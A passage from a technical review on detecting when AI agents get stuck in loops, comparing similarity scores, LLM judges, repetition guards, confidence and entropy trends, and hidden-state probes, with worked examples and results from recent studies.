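Most of the similarity method's false alarms came from a tool that returns daily share prices. When a user asks to compare two companies, the agent calls the tool once for each. George and colleagues found that the two outputs had very similar embeddings even when the prices differed substantially. The outputs presumably share field names, layout and many dates, and differ mainly in the numbers.

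Embedding models are poor at representing numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers were a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model scored a point if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Average accuracy across the models and number formats was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit whole numbers, it was 50%.

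Some models did better on some formats. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8 but did no better than guessing on four-digit numbers. The test is also more demanding than loop detection, because a model must represent which number satisfies a condition, while a loop detector only needs embeddings that show two numbers differ. Still, the results support the explanation that the embeddings of the price series hardly reflected the prices.

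The same weakness matters outside finance. In the productive invoice run, an embedding may treat "six tests failed" and "four tests failed" as nearly the same, even though the drop from six to four is the evidence of progress. A harness can avoid this by extracting numbers such as test counts, prices or error codes, comparing them directly, and using the embedding only for the remaining text.

### A graded stagnation score

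Cao and colleagues needed a score for each step rather than a yes-or-no label for each run. They were studying distillation, in which a small student model learns from the successful runs of a larger teacher model, in this case GPT-4.1. The students learned to use tools but often got stuck, for example by repeatedly sending nearly identical web searches.

They scored stagnation in three ways. Two use the maximum similarity described above, once with ROUGE-L and once with embeddings. For the third, GPT-5.4 acts as judge. It reads the task and the whole run, with each tool result cut to 600 characters, and gives every turn after the first a score between 0 and 1:

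- 0.0 means an entirely new direction.
- 0.4 means a minor overlap with earlier turns, with meaningful new elements.
- 0.6 means a similar strategy with only superficial variation.
- 0.8 means nearly the same action or reasoning as before.
- 1.0 means a near-verbatim copy of an action that has already failed.

The later invoice edits would probably score about 0.6 or higher. Unlike the other two scores, the judge's score can reflect whether earlier attempts failed and whether the new one builds on what they found. But keeping only the first 600 characters of a result may remove the evidence, because many test programs print the number of failures at the end of a long output.

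The judge also reads the finished run before it scores any turn, so the score for turn 3 may reflect what happened at turn 8. A live detector has only the steps so far, so it would have to query the judge again as the run continues and might get different scores.

The three scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98 for three student models of different sizes. Counting words may therefore be enough for these agents, without a judge. However, the student models had at most 4 billion parameters and their stagnation was severe, with word-overlap scores close to 0.9 in some cases. An agent that repeats itself almost word for word will score high on any measure. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how the scores would compare on stronger agents that describe the same failed idea in new terms, where an embedding or a judge should be most useful.

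Cao and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold. Tasks differ in how much harmless overlap they involve, so they compared the student's average score with the teacher's on the same task:

Δ*S* = average *S* over the student's turns − average *S* over the teacher's turns

Subtracting the teacher's score corrects for some of the repetition that the task requires. This works in training, where every task has a successful teacher run. A live agent usually has no such run, although a harness could instead use the typical scores of successful runs on similar tasks.

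Training the students to reduce this gap improved their results. With ordinary distillation, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.2% accuracy on mathematics problems and questions that required web searches. Adding a penalty for wrong answers raised this to 76.4%, a penalty for stagnation to 77.3%, and both together to 78.0%. The stagnation score therefore seems to provide useful information beyond whether the answer was right, though the differences are small.

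Cao and colleagues also tried a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to choose tokens it has already used, but this did not have the same effect. At the strongest setting, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the search questions fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. A model can use different words while keeping the same approach, and it may need to repeat some words, such as the name it is searching for.

### Letting a judge stop the run

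McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a judge to stop runs. They let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and wanted to avoid paying for endless near-copies. Their "repetition guard" works as follows:

1. After each submission, it looks back over the agent's most recent turns and collects the unbroken series that contains only submissions. A command or a Python script between two answers ends the series.
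2. If the series has at least three submissions, it sends them all to GPT-4o-mini and asks whether they are semantically equivalent.
3. If the judge replies "same", the guard ends the run. If it replies "different", the run continues.

For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the guard considers all the answers in the run and ignores the tool calls between them, so it doesn't penalise an agent for doing calculations.

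Because the judge receives the whole series, one different answer at the start could keep any number of later copies from being detected if the judge answers the question strictly. Sending only the last three submissions would avoid this. McFadyen and colleagues note that the judge may be stricter in some subjects than in others.

The guard lets a run continue as long as its answers differ. A limit on the number of answers would have taken less compute, but it would also have stopped useful retries. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain from retrying.

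Three equivalent answers are evidence of a stuck run only when the model is told whether its answers are correct. In one condition, the harness gave this feedback and ended the run at the first correct answer, so a model that gave three equivalent answers was repeating an answer already marked wrong. In the other condition, the harness replied only that it had saved the answer, so a model might repeat an answer because it had settled on it, perhaps correctly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, models without feedback tended to reach a correct answer and stay with it. Stopping after three equivalent answers is reasonable in both conditions.

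### How far to trust a judge

A judge may catch many loops only because it flags many runs, including correct ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) demonstrates this problem with a simulated support desk. It takes correct runs, inserts a fault into one step, and has a 14-billion-parameter model look for the faulty runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the judge was given only the user's request and that reply, it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. Its input was identical to that for the correct runs, so it could not have detected the faults and was flagging correct runs at the same rate.

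The remedy is to subtract the flag rate on matching correct runs from the rate on faulty ones. For those four fault types, the difference was zero. When prompted to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. A loop judge therefore needs access to the steps, and its tests need to include matching runs without a loop. The near-perfect result may not carry over to loops, though, because each fault was in a single step and a loop spans several.

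Problems that span several turns appear to be harder for judges. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a live food-ordering agent. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers had found, and it missed problems more often when they involved more turns. The judge's instructions covered intent, brand voice and personalisation, so a judge with instructions about repetition might do better.

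Artificial test data can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied a benchmark whose makers had inserted one error into each run of a text-game agent. A simple classifier that scored each step by its words alone found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. The classifier never compared two steps, so a judge can score well on this benchmark without being able to compare them. On a second benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of the failures that agents had produced on their own. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the agents' own failures. A test of a loop judge should therefore use loops that agents fell into on their own.

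### When similar drafts mean convergence

In some agent systems, growing similarity is the expected result of success. In a writer-critic loop, one model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. As the answer improves, there should be less to change. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, uses this to decide when to stop. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of draft *t*, the distance from the previous draft is

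*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. That corresponds to a cosine similarity above 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the IBM hybrid. Two rounds are necessary because distances fluctuate. They fell on average over a run, but fell at every step in only about 5% of runs.

One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The distances at rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at round 4. The draft grew from 82 words at round 2 to 162 at round 4, but another model scored its quality at 0.62 both times, on a scale from 0 to 1.

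This calculation could give the same result for a stuck writer that keeps making small changes to a wrong answer. Embeddings can show that the drafts have stopped changing, but not whether they are any good. In the invoice run, the failing test shows that the agent is stuck, because similar edits that keep producing the same failure cannot be converging on a solution. A writer-critic loop often has no such test, and the critic may not be a good substitute. When Shrivastava let only the critic's approval end the loop, every run reached the six-round limit.

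On 60 test questions, semantic stopping used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. Quality was almost the same (0.004 lower), although the scores varied too much to rule out a small loss. When the quality score was also checked after every round, token use was 129% higher than in the six-round loop.

But simpler rules did as well or better. Always stopping after three rounds saved 53% of the tokens at about the same quality. Stopping after the first draft saved 86% and had the highest average score of any practical rule, 0.700 against 0.670 for six rounds. The questions had short answers that often needed no revision, so longer writing tasks might favour the semantic rule. Choosing the best draft for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.785, but neither the distance between drafts nor the change in their quality scores identified that draft during the run.

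## Measuring confidence and the direction of its trend

Similar attempts can mean that an agent has settled on the right answer or that it is stuck on a wrong one, and the model's confidence might help distinguish the two. To use it, a harness must measure confidence at each step, compute a trend from the measurements, and have a rule for whether a rise or a fall is the warning sign. Researchers disagree on the direction. Some methods raise an alarm when confidence is low, while studies of looping agents find unusually high confidence.

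### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to ask. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three ways to get a number between 0 and 100 at every step:

- **In the tool call.** The model writes its reasoning and the other arguments, then adds its confidence as the final field.
- **In a tag.** The model states its confidence after its reasoning but before the tool call.
- **In a separate call.** After each step, the harness queries the model again just for the number.

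All three methods showed the same overall trend, so the choice depends mostly on overhead and side effects. The first two add only a few tokens, but the confidence score becomes part of the history and may influence later steps. A separate call does not affect the run but requires an extra query per step.

Some designers want an agent's confidence ratings to influence its later steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) have the model output a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation of its doubts with every action. They keep both in the agent's memory so that earlier doubts make later steps more cautious. A harness that does this changes the run as well as measuring it, so a threshold set on such runs may not suit an agent that never sees its own ratings.

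The confidence score also depends on how the question is worded. *Last Step Matters* asks how likely the step is to yield valuable information, not how likely the task is to succeed. The agent in the stuck invoice run could be 95% sure that rerunning the test will be informative but only 35% sure that it will ever fix the bug.

### Reading confidence from the model's output

A harness can also estimate confidence from the probabilities behind the model's words. The usual measure is token entropy, averaged over the tokens of a step:

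*H* = (1/*T*) Σⱼ ( −Σₖ *p*ⱼₖ log *p*ⱼₖ )

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ⱼₖ is the probability of candidate *k* at position *j*. Many systems return probabilities for only the few most likely candidates. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring how agents behave, rescales these to add up to 1 before calculating the entropy. This can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, and 200 other tokens share the remaining 20% equally. The full entropy is about 3.3 bits, but the entropy of the rescaled top three is only 1.3 bits. Entropies are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of candidates.

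The result also depends on which tokens the harness includes. A model may assign lower probabilities to the tokens in its reasoning and then probabilities near 1 to the tokens in a command. An average over the whole step would mix the two, and long reasoning would outweigh a short command.

Another measure, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether its own output is correct. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, calculated this and 13 other measures at every step of two agents' runs. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to get the token probabilities. They left out methods that compare several samples, because these require several generations per step.

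Sampling does work without access to probabilities, though. When Zhang and colleagues' agent reconsiders a step, it generates three candidates. Each action's score is the sum of the stated confidences of the candidates that propose it, divided by three. If two candidates propose action A with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one proposes B with 0.95, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.32, so the two candidates that agree outweigh the single more confident one.

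The most direct signals come from hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a condition, such as a loop, from these vectors.

| Measure | What the harness needs | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A line in the prompt or an extra call per step | Yes |
| Agreement between samples | Several outputs per step | Yes, at several times the cost |
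| Token entropy | Probabilities of at least the top few tokens | Only if the provider returns them |
| P(True) | The probability of one particular answer | Only if the provider returns it |
| Hidden-state probe | Internal vectors and labelled examples | No |

Zhang and colleagues used stated confidence with closed models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They prefer it even when token probabilities are available, because training on human feedback often leaves those probabilities poorly calibrated. But the model has also learned to write its stated confidence, which may not change when its chance of success does.

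### Turning a series into a trend

Suppose a harness asks for confidence after each of five attempts. The table shows three invented runs.

| Run | Stated confidence (%) | Last | Minimum | Mean | Slope per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting | 80, 75, 60, 50, 35 | 35 | 35 | 60 | −11.5 |
| Recovering | 80, 40, 75, 80, 80 | 80 | 40 | 71 | +4.0 |
| Fixated | 80, 85, 90, 90, 95 | 95 | 80 | 88 | +3.5 |

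Zhang and colleagues define the last value, minimum and mean over a whole run. The minimum reflects the idea that a run is only as reliable as its least certain step. If a harness updated the minimum after each step during a run, it could fall but never rise. The recovering run would keep its minimum of 40 however well it went afterwards, and longer runs would tend to have lower minimums because they contain more readings.

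Unlike the running minimum, the mean of the last *w* readings can rise again after a drop. It also reduces the effect of a single odd reading, but it responds more slowly to changes in confidence as *w* grows.

The slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the readings in the window:

slope = Σ (*i* − *ī*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / Σ (*i* − *ī*)²

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence at attempt *i*, and the bars mark averages. For the doubting run, the slope is −115 / 10 = −11.5 points per attempt. The slope doesn't depend on the level of confidence, so the recovering and fixated runs have almost the same slope even though only one went through a period of doubt. If entropy is used instead of confidence, a negative slope means rising confidence.

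None of these measures determines whether a change is larger than the usual variation. The Mann–Whitney U test can, by comparing recent readings with a baseline:

1. Take the entropies of the last five actions, such as 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40.
2. Take five entropies from normal behaviour, such as 0.35, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.10.
3. Compare every recent value with every baseline value, and count the pairs in which the recent one is lower. Here that is 24 of 25 pairs.
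4. Calculate how often chance alone would give a count at least this high. With groups of five, it would happen in 2 of the 252 possible orderings, or 0.8% of the time.

The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme reading cannot dominate it. But it assumes independent readings, and readings from an agent's consecutive steps usually aren't independent. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. Even with independent readings, a harness that ran the test on 20 separate windows of a normal run would have about a 15% chance of at least one result this extreme.

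### Low confidence as the warning

Zhang and colleagues' rule uses the agent's stated confidence at each step, not its trend. If confidence falls below a threshold, typically 0.8 or higher, the agent discards its proposed action and reconsiders, using its own explanation of what it was unsure about. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent would reconsider from the second attempt onward in the doubting run, at the second and third attempts in the recovering run, and never in the fixated run.

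*StepGuard* (2026), a method for web-browsing agents, also makes the agent reflect when confidence is low. Its results depend on how low confidence must be to trigger reflection. At the most sensitive settings, the agent reconsidered steps on which it was fairly confident, which disrupted correct reasoning and added computation. At the least sensitive setting, it rarely corrected itself, and performance fell towards that of an agent without the method.

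*StepGuard* also reports that an untrained 3-billion-parameter model's average confidence fell from easy to medium to hard tasks, and treats this as evidence that the measure captures real uncertainty. This is a problem for detecting stuck runs, because a rule based on low confidence would fire more often on hard tasks even if the agent were making steady progress.

*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) provides better evidence for the direction of change. A language model judged whether each tool call by two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models was good or bad. For both models, in all three domains tested, entropy consistently fell after good calls and often rose after bad ones. This fits the intuition that a useful result settles a question and a useless one leaves the agent less certain. A rule that treated every fall in entropy as the start of a loop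 would therefore flag many good calls.

### High confidence as the warning

By contrast, *TIDE*, which measured how often agents repeat a cycle of states, found that the average entropy of their actions was lower inside these loops than outside them. It interprets this as overconfidence, with the agent fixed on a wrong path.

An alternative explanation is that some environments offer few possible actions, which makes both repetition and low entropy more likely. *TIDE* responds that agents also loop in graphical interfaces, where they have many more options. So loops don't require a small set of actions, but this doesn't show that entropy is low when agents loop in graphical interfaces.

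The comparison also doesn't show whether low entropy comes before the loop or after it starts. A model tends to continue patterns in its prompt, so each repeat in the history may make the next one more probable. Low entropy could therefore be a result of the loop, which would make it useful for confirming a loop but not for predicting one.

*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, examines how agents that work through a command line behave before they start looping. One model looped in 26.7% of runs and another in 13.7%. Action entropy started to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. The paper's detector uses the Mann–Whitney test to compare a sliding window of recent action entropies with a non-loop baseline. The harness can use the size of the difference as a risk score and intervene early, for example by raising the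 temperature or summarising the history.

A rule that triggers when confidence drops would miss these runs, because confidence keeps rising as the agent nears the loop. But the early warning is useful only in long runs. The invoice agent has already repeated its failed approach several times by step 8, which is too soon for a decline over tens of turns to appear.

Entropy can also fall during productive routine work. An agent that renames the same function in 40 files should become more certain of each edit as it goes. If the baseline came from more varied work, the test could flag this run too. A baseline from successful runs of similar tasks would reduce the problem.

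A fall in entropy after a tool result does not show whether a run is going well. Zhou and colleagues recorded entropy for two open models on mathematics and expert-level questions, with and without a harness. Entropy often fell after tool feedback whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long runs with wrong answers had low average entropy.

The direction of the relationship between confidence and failure can vary between models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, low P(True) weakly predicted failure for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3.6-35B, the AUROC was 0.44, so a rule based on low confidence would have done slightly worse than guessing.

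### The mix of tools is a different quantity

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) proposes a warning based on a rise in entropy. It defines a *meltdown* as a change from coherent work to incoherent behaviour, such as looping, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. This warning appears to contradict the findings on loops, but it measures the entropy of something else.

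Token entropy describes the options a model considers before it acts. Khanal and colleagues calculate entropy from the tools it has already used. If *p*ᵢ is tool *i*'s share of the calls in a window of five steps, then

*H*(*t*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The meltdown onset is the first step at which this exceeds 1.711 bits and is also higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls can produce only a few values:

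| Calls per tool | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

The first condition therefore requires at least four different tools in five calls. The stuck invoice run alternates between editing and testing, so its entropy never exceeds 0.97 bits and never triggers the measure. The measure would also miss an agent that repeats one call forever, which has an entropy of 0. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, edits the file and runs a test could trigger it while working normally.

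The two kinds of entropy can change independently. A model can assign high probability to every action it takes while using many tools, or call one tool repeatedly while spreading probability across many possible arguments. The tool-based measure needs only a log of tool calls, so it works with closed models.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten models on 396 tasks. On the longest tasks, which would take a person at least two hours, the measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. The median onset was step 17 for DeepSeek and step 24 for MiniMax. For each of the other eight models, the measure flagged no more than 4% of runs at any task length. Yet DeepSeek and MiniMax also had the best partial-completion scores on the longest tasks, 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1.

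Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. Their example is an agent that calls one tool repeatedly with small changes to its arguments, but that would lower the entropy of the tool mix. A simpler explanation is that stronger models use a wider range of tools, which raises the entropy whether or not anything has gone wrong. The study's harness also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, which removed many ordinary loops from the comparison. A rise in the variety of tools might help find disorganised runs, but it is a poor signal of repetition.

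### Warnings in hidden states

The clearest evidence that confidence can both rise and fall around a loop comes from reasoning text. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that get stuck while reasoning through a single answer without tools. They built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause this, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and path planning. Some models repeated digits, while others repeated statements, typically trying a solution, doubting it and trying it again.

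Just before the repetition began, the text contained unusually many high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait", which open a new attempt or objection. The model was already returning to the same ideas in different words before it repeated any sentence word for word. When the repetition started, entropy dropped sharply towards zero. A rule that checked only for low entropy would therefore detect the loop late, and one that checked only for high entropy would stop flagging it once the repetition was under way.

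This pattern and the long decline in entropy among terminal agents seem to conflict, possibly because the studies measured different things. A model could show more doubt in its reasoning while becoming more certain of its next command. Measuring both in the same agent would test that explanation.

To predict statement loops, Duan, Pang and colleagues average the hidden states of each sentence in the model's last layer. A linear probe turns the average *h*ᵢ into a score, *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵀ*h*ᵢ + *b*, which is above zero when the sentence resembles those in a loop. The detector then adds up the evidence:

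*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total of each score minus a reference value *r*, the average score in normal text, and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. It ignores brief spikes but responds to a sustained shift. With *r* = 0.2, the scores 0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 produce totals of 0, 0.7, 0, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.1. The low third score cancels the first spike, while the last three scores accumulate. The detector raises an alarm only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

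Across eight models, it caught between 64% and 76% of loops before the repetition began. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) in advance. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal texts. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger a warning, early detection rose to between 72% and 86%, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

These rates come from test sets with equal numbers of looping and normal texts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detector caught 76% of loops with a false-alarm rate of 28%, so about 73% of its alarms were correct. On a broader set of graduate-level questions, this model fell into statement loops 6.25% of the time. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 15% of alarms on that set would be correct.

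Probes trained on text already inside a loop told it apart from normal text with more than 99% accuracy, so recognising a loop is much easier than predicting one. Most agents can't use a probe, because the provider keeps the model's hidden states private. Closed models may also need probes less. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 fell into statement loops on 0.29% of the 700 problems, compared with 44.86% for the worst open model. These results cover repetition within one answer, not repeated attempts with tools.

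### Repetition at constant entropy

A model can start looping without a fall in entropy, so a detector can't rely on that fall to confirm every loop. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) adjusted the temperature as a model wrote to hold the entropy of the next token at a chosen value. The text still became repetitive when that value was low enough. At 1.0 nat (1.44 bits), only about 5% of texts avoided collapse.

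At an entropy of 2.0 nats, exact loops were less common, but the model still reused templates or returned to the same ideas. This entropy is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, so the model was far from certain of each token.

Entropy can miss repetition because it measures the spread of options at one moment, not whether the same options keep coming back. A program that chooses with equal probability between "check the tax rate" and "check the rounding" has an entropy of 1 bit at every choice, even after it has tried both and can only repeat them.

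Du and Tanaka-Ishii therefore measure how much of the space of possible states the model visits. They represent each moment by the vector of log-probabilities for the next token, and calculate *C*(ε), the fraction of pairs of moments whose vectors lie closer together than a distance ε. The correlation dimension *d* describes how this fraction grows:

*C*(ε) ∝ ε*ᵈ*

If the states lie along a line, doubling ε roughly doubles the number of close pairs, so *d* is 1. If they fill a flat surface, the number quadruples and *d* is 2. In normal text, the states move through many dimensions, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii count a text as collapsed when *d* is 8 or lower. They call this narrowing of the model's path *geometric collapse*. In one example, the dimension fell sharply as the text collapsed, whereas entropy had been fluctuating well before any loop.

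The 5% figure depends on the cut-off of 8 in their definition of collapse. But they also counted exact loops in the text, and these became more common under the same conditions. Most of the experiments had a 4-billion-parameter base model continue a philosophical passage, which is unlike the work of an agent that receives new tool results. They also forced entropy to stay constant, which doesn't normally happen. The results therefore don't contradict the decline in entropy seen in terminal agents, but they show that repetition can occur without one, so stable entropy doesn't prove that a run is healthy.

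*RAGEN-2* found a similar problem in agents being trained with reinforcement learning. Their reasoning turned into stock phrases that hardly depended on the task, while entropy stayed stable. Entropy measured the variety of responses to a single input, so it did not reflect that different inputs were getting much the same response.

### Comparing confidence with the evidence

One way to avoid the conflict over direction is to ask how confident the agent should be, given its evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for web-search agents in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*. They argue that uncertainty is reasonable when the retrieved documents conflict, but that it is suspicious for an agent to be uncertain when the documents agree or highly confident when they conflict.

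After each search, their monitor groups the documents by meaning, using embeddings, and calculates the entropy of the groups. This *searching entropy* (SE) is 0 if all the documents fall into one group and 2 bits if they are split evenly among four. The monitor also calculates the average token entropy of the agent's reasoning (RE). Using steps from successful runs, it fits a line that predicts one from the other, and then measures the difference:

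expected RE = *a* × SE + *b*

ε = RE − expected RE

It flags a step if ε is more than *k* standard deviations from zero in either direction. A flag triggers a slower check that draws on examples from past runs.

Suppose *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and the monitor allows a difference of 0.2. An agent's reasoning has an entropy of 0.8 bits in each of these cases:

| Searching entropy | Expected reasoning entropy | Difference | Result |
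|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (documents agree) | 0.4 | +0.4 | Flagged as too uncertain |
| 1 (two equal groups) | 0.9 | −0.1 | Normal |
| 2 (four equal groups) | 1.4 | −0.6 | Flagged as too confident |

The same confidence is too low in the first case and too high in the last, so no single threshold on reasoning entropy could classify all three cases correctly.

This rule can miss an agent that rewords a search and keeps getting the same irrelevant pages. If those pages agree with one another, searching entropy and reasoning entropy would both be low, as the line predicts, and the monitor would not flag the agent. The rule also needs a set of retrieved documents, which the invoice agent doesn't have. A harness for coding agents could instead compare confidence with test results, and treat rising confidence as suspicious when the same test keeps failing in the same way.

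## How early confidence separates failing from successful runs

A confidence alarm is useful only if confidence starts to differ between failing and successful runs while there is still time to act. *Last Step Matters* measured when this happens in deep research, where an agent answers a difficult question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. The agent's stated confidence predicted the outcome well at the end of a run but poorly halfway through.

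### The experiment

The agents could search Google or read a web page, with a limit of 80 tool calls per run. They ran on five open-weight models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model attempted every question eight times.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 200 | 31.6 | 32.0% |
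| BrowseComp-zh (a Chinese counterpart) | 289 | 20.7 | 49.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 157 | 13.5 | 34.1% |

The researchers recorded the model's stated confidence at every step, along with four measures based on token probabilities, including entropy. At 11 evenly spaced points in each run, from 0% to 100% of its length, they tried to predict the run's outcome using only the steps so far. They excluded runs with fewer than 11 steps, which probably removed many attempts at Humanity's Last Exam. They calculated an AUROC for each of the 15 model-benchmark pairs and averaged the results.

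### Halfway and at the end

At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 for GLM-4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-27B on BrowseComp. At the halfway point, no measure had a mean above 0.60. Even at 90% of the run, every mean was below 0.70, so most of the improvement came in the last tenth.

Unlike the experiment, a live harness also could not identify a run's halfway point. Step 15 might be the middle of a 30-step run or almost the end of a 16-step one.

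Using more of the confidence history barely improved prediction. The researchers compared six ways of reducing the readings to one number: the latest reading, the mean of the last three or five, the mean so far, the highest so far and the lowest so far. Halfway through the run, the lowest so far did best, but it raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. They also trained three kinds of classifier on five measures together, but none predicted better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

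None of the six summaries measures a slope, so these results do not show whether the direction of a confidence trend predicts failure better than the level of confidence does.

Larger models were not consistently better at early prediction. At the halfway point, the largest model, Kimi K2.6, had an average AUROC of 0.67 across the three benchmarks, but the second largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the lowest average, 0.56.

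### Path switching

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early results to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another during a run. Confidence in the old line is then a weak predictor of the outcome. Suppose the invoice agent had stated 35% confidence at step 8, then stopped editing and checked which copy of the program the test imports. Its low confidence would have been reasonable, but a harness that used it to predict failure would have been wrong.

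The researchers searched the agents' text for 24 patterns that announce a change of direction, such as "let me try a different approach". To check this method, they annotated 200 BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 by hand. Almost every switch that the patterns found was real (precision 99.9%), but the patterns missed about a quarter of the switches (recall 75.9%). The true numbers are therefore probably higher than these:

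| Benchmark | Runs with a switch | Average switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 1.3 |

If switching makes early confidence uninformative, confidence should become more informative once the agent stops switching. The researchers tested this by measuring the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, where 0 means no relation. In the five steps before the last detected switch, the correlation's absolute value stayed below 0.15. The correlation then rose steadily, reaching 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after the switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, it rose similarly for easy, medium and hard questions.

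This fits the explanation but does not prove it. The steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so confidence might have improved without any switch. Comparing these runs with runs of similar length in which the agent never changed direction would help separate the two effects.

The finding is also hard to use during a run, because a harness can identify the last switch only after the run ends.

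The patterns can also mislead in stuck runs because they detect when an agent announces a new approach, whether or not the approach is new. The invoice agent might write "let me try a different approach" and then move the tax calculation into a new function while still editing the wrong copy of the program. Counting such announcements would make this run look more flexible than it is.

### Overconfidence and alarm thresholds

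The models were overconfident throughout. Halfway through a run, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. The fall came from the unsuccessful runs. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in unsuccessful ones.

The gap between 77% and 31% needs some caution because, under the main prompt, the model rated the value of the next step rather than the likely outcome of the run. The prompt also instructed it to lower its score if similar calls had already found nothing valuable, so the score partly reflected the model's own judgment about repetition. Even so, it was a weak early predictor. The two alternative prompts, which were about reaching a correct answer, produced the same pattern for the one model in that comparison.

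Overconfidence alone does not lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 40 points from every score would bring the average closer to a low success rate but leave the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The early scores were weak because they ranked the runs badly.

Extreme overconfidence can hide the difference between failing and successful runs. If a model states 99% for every run, each pair of a failing and a successful run is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

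A fixed threshold is more sensitive to overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* predicted failure whenever confidence was below 0.8 or 0.9. The last two columns below show approximate counts for 100 runs, of which 62 fail, based on its average precision and recall.

| Point in run | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Failures caught (of 62) | False alarms (of 38 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 38 | 18 |
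| Halfway | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 60 | 33 |
| End | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 29 | 2 |
| End | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 47 | 6 |

At the halfway point, the 0.9 threshold flags about 93 of the 100 runs, so it appears to catch nearly every failure. Its precision is 0.64, almost the same as the 0.62 a harness would get by flagging all 100. At the end, the same threshold is much more selective, so the paper recommends using final confidence to decide whether to restart a run.

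### Coding agents

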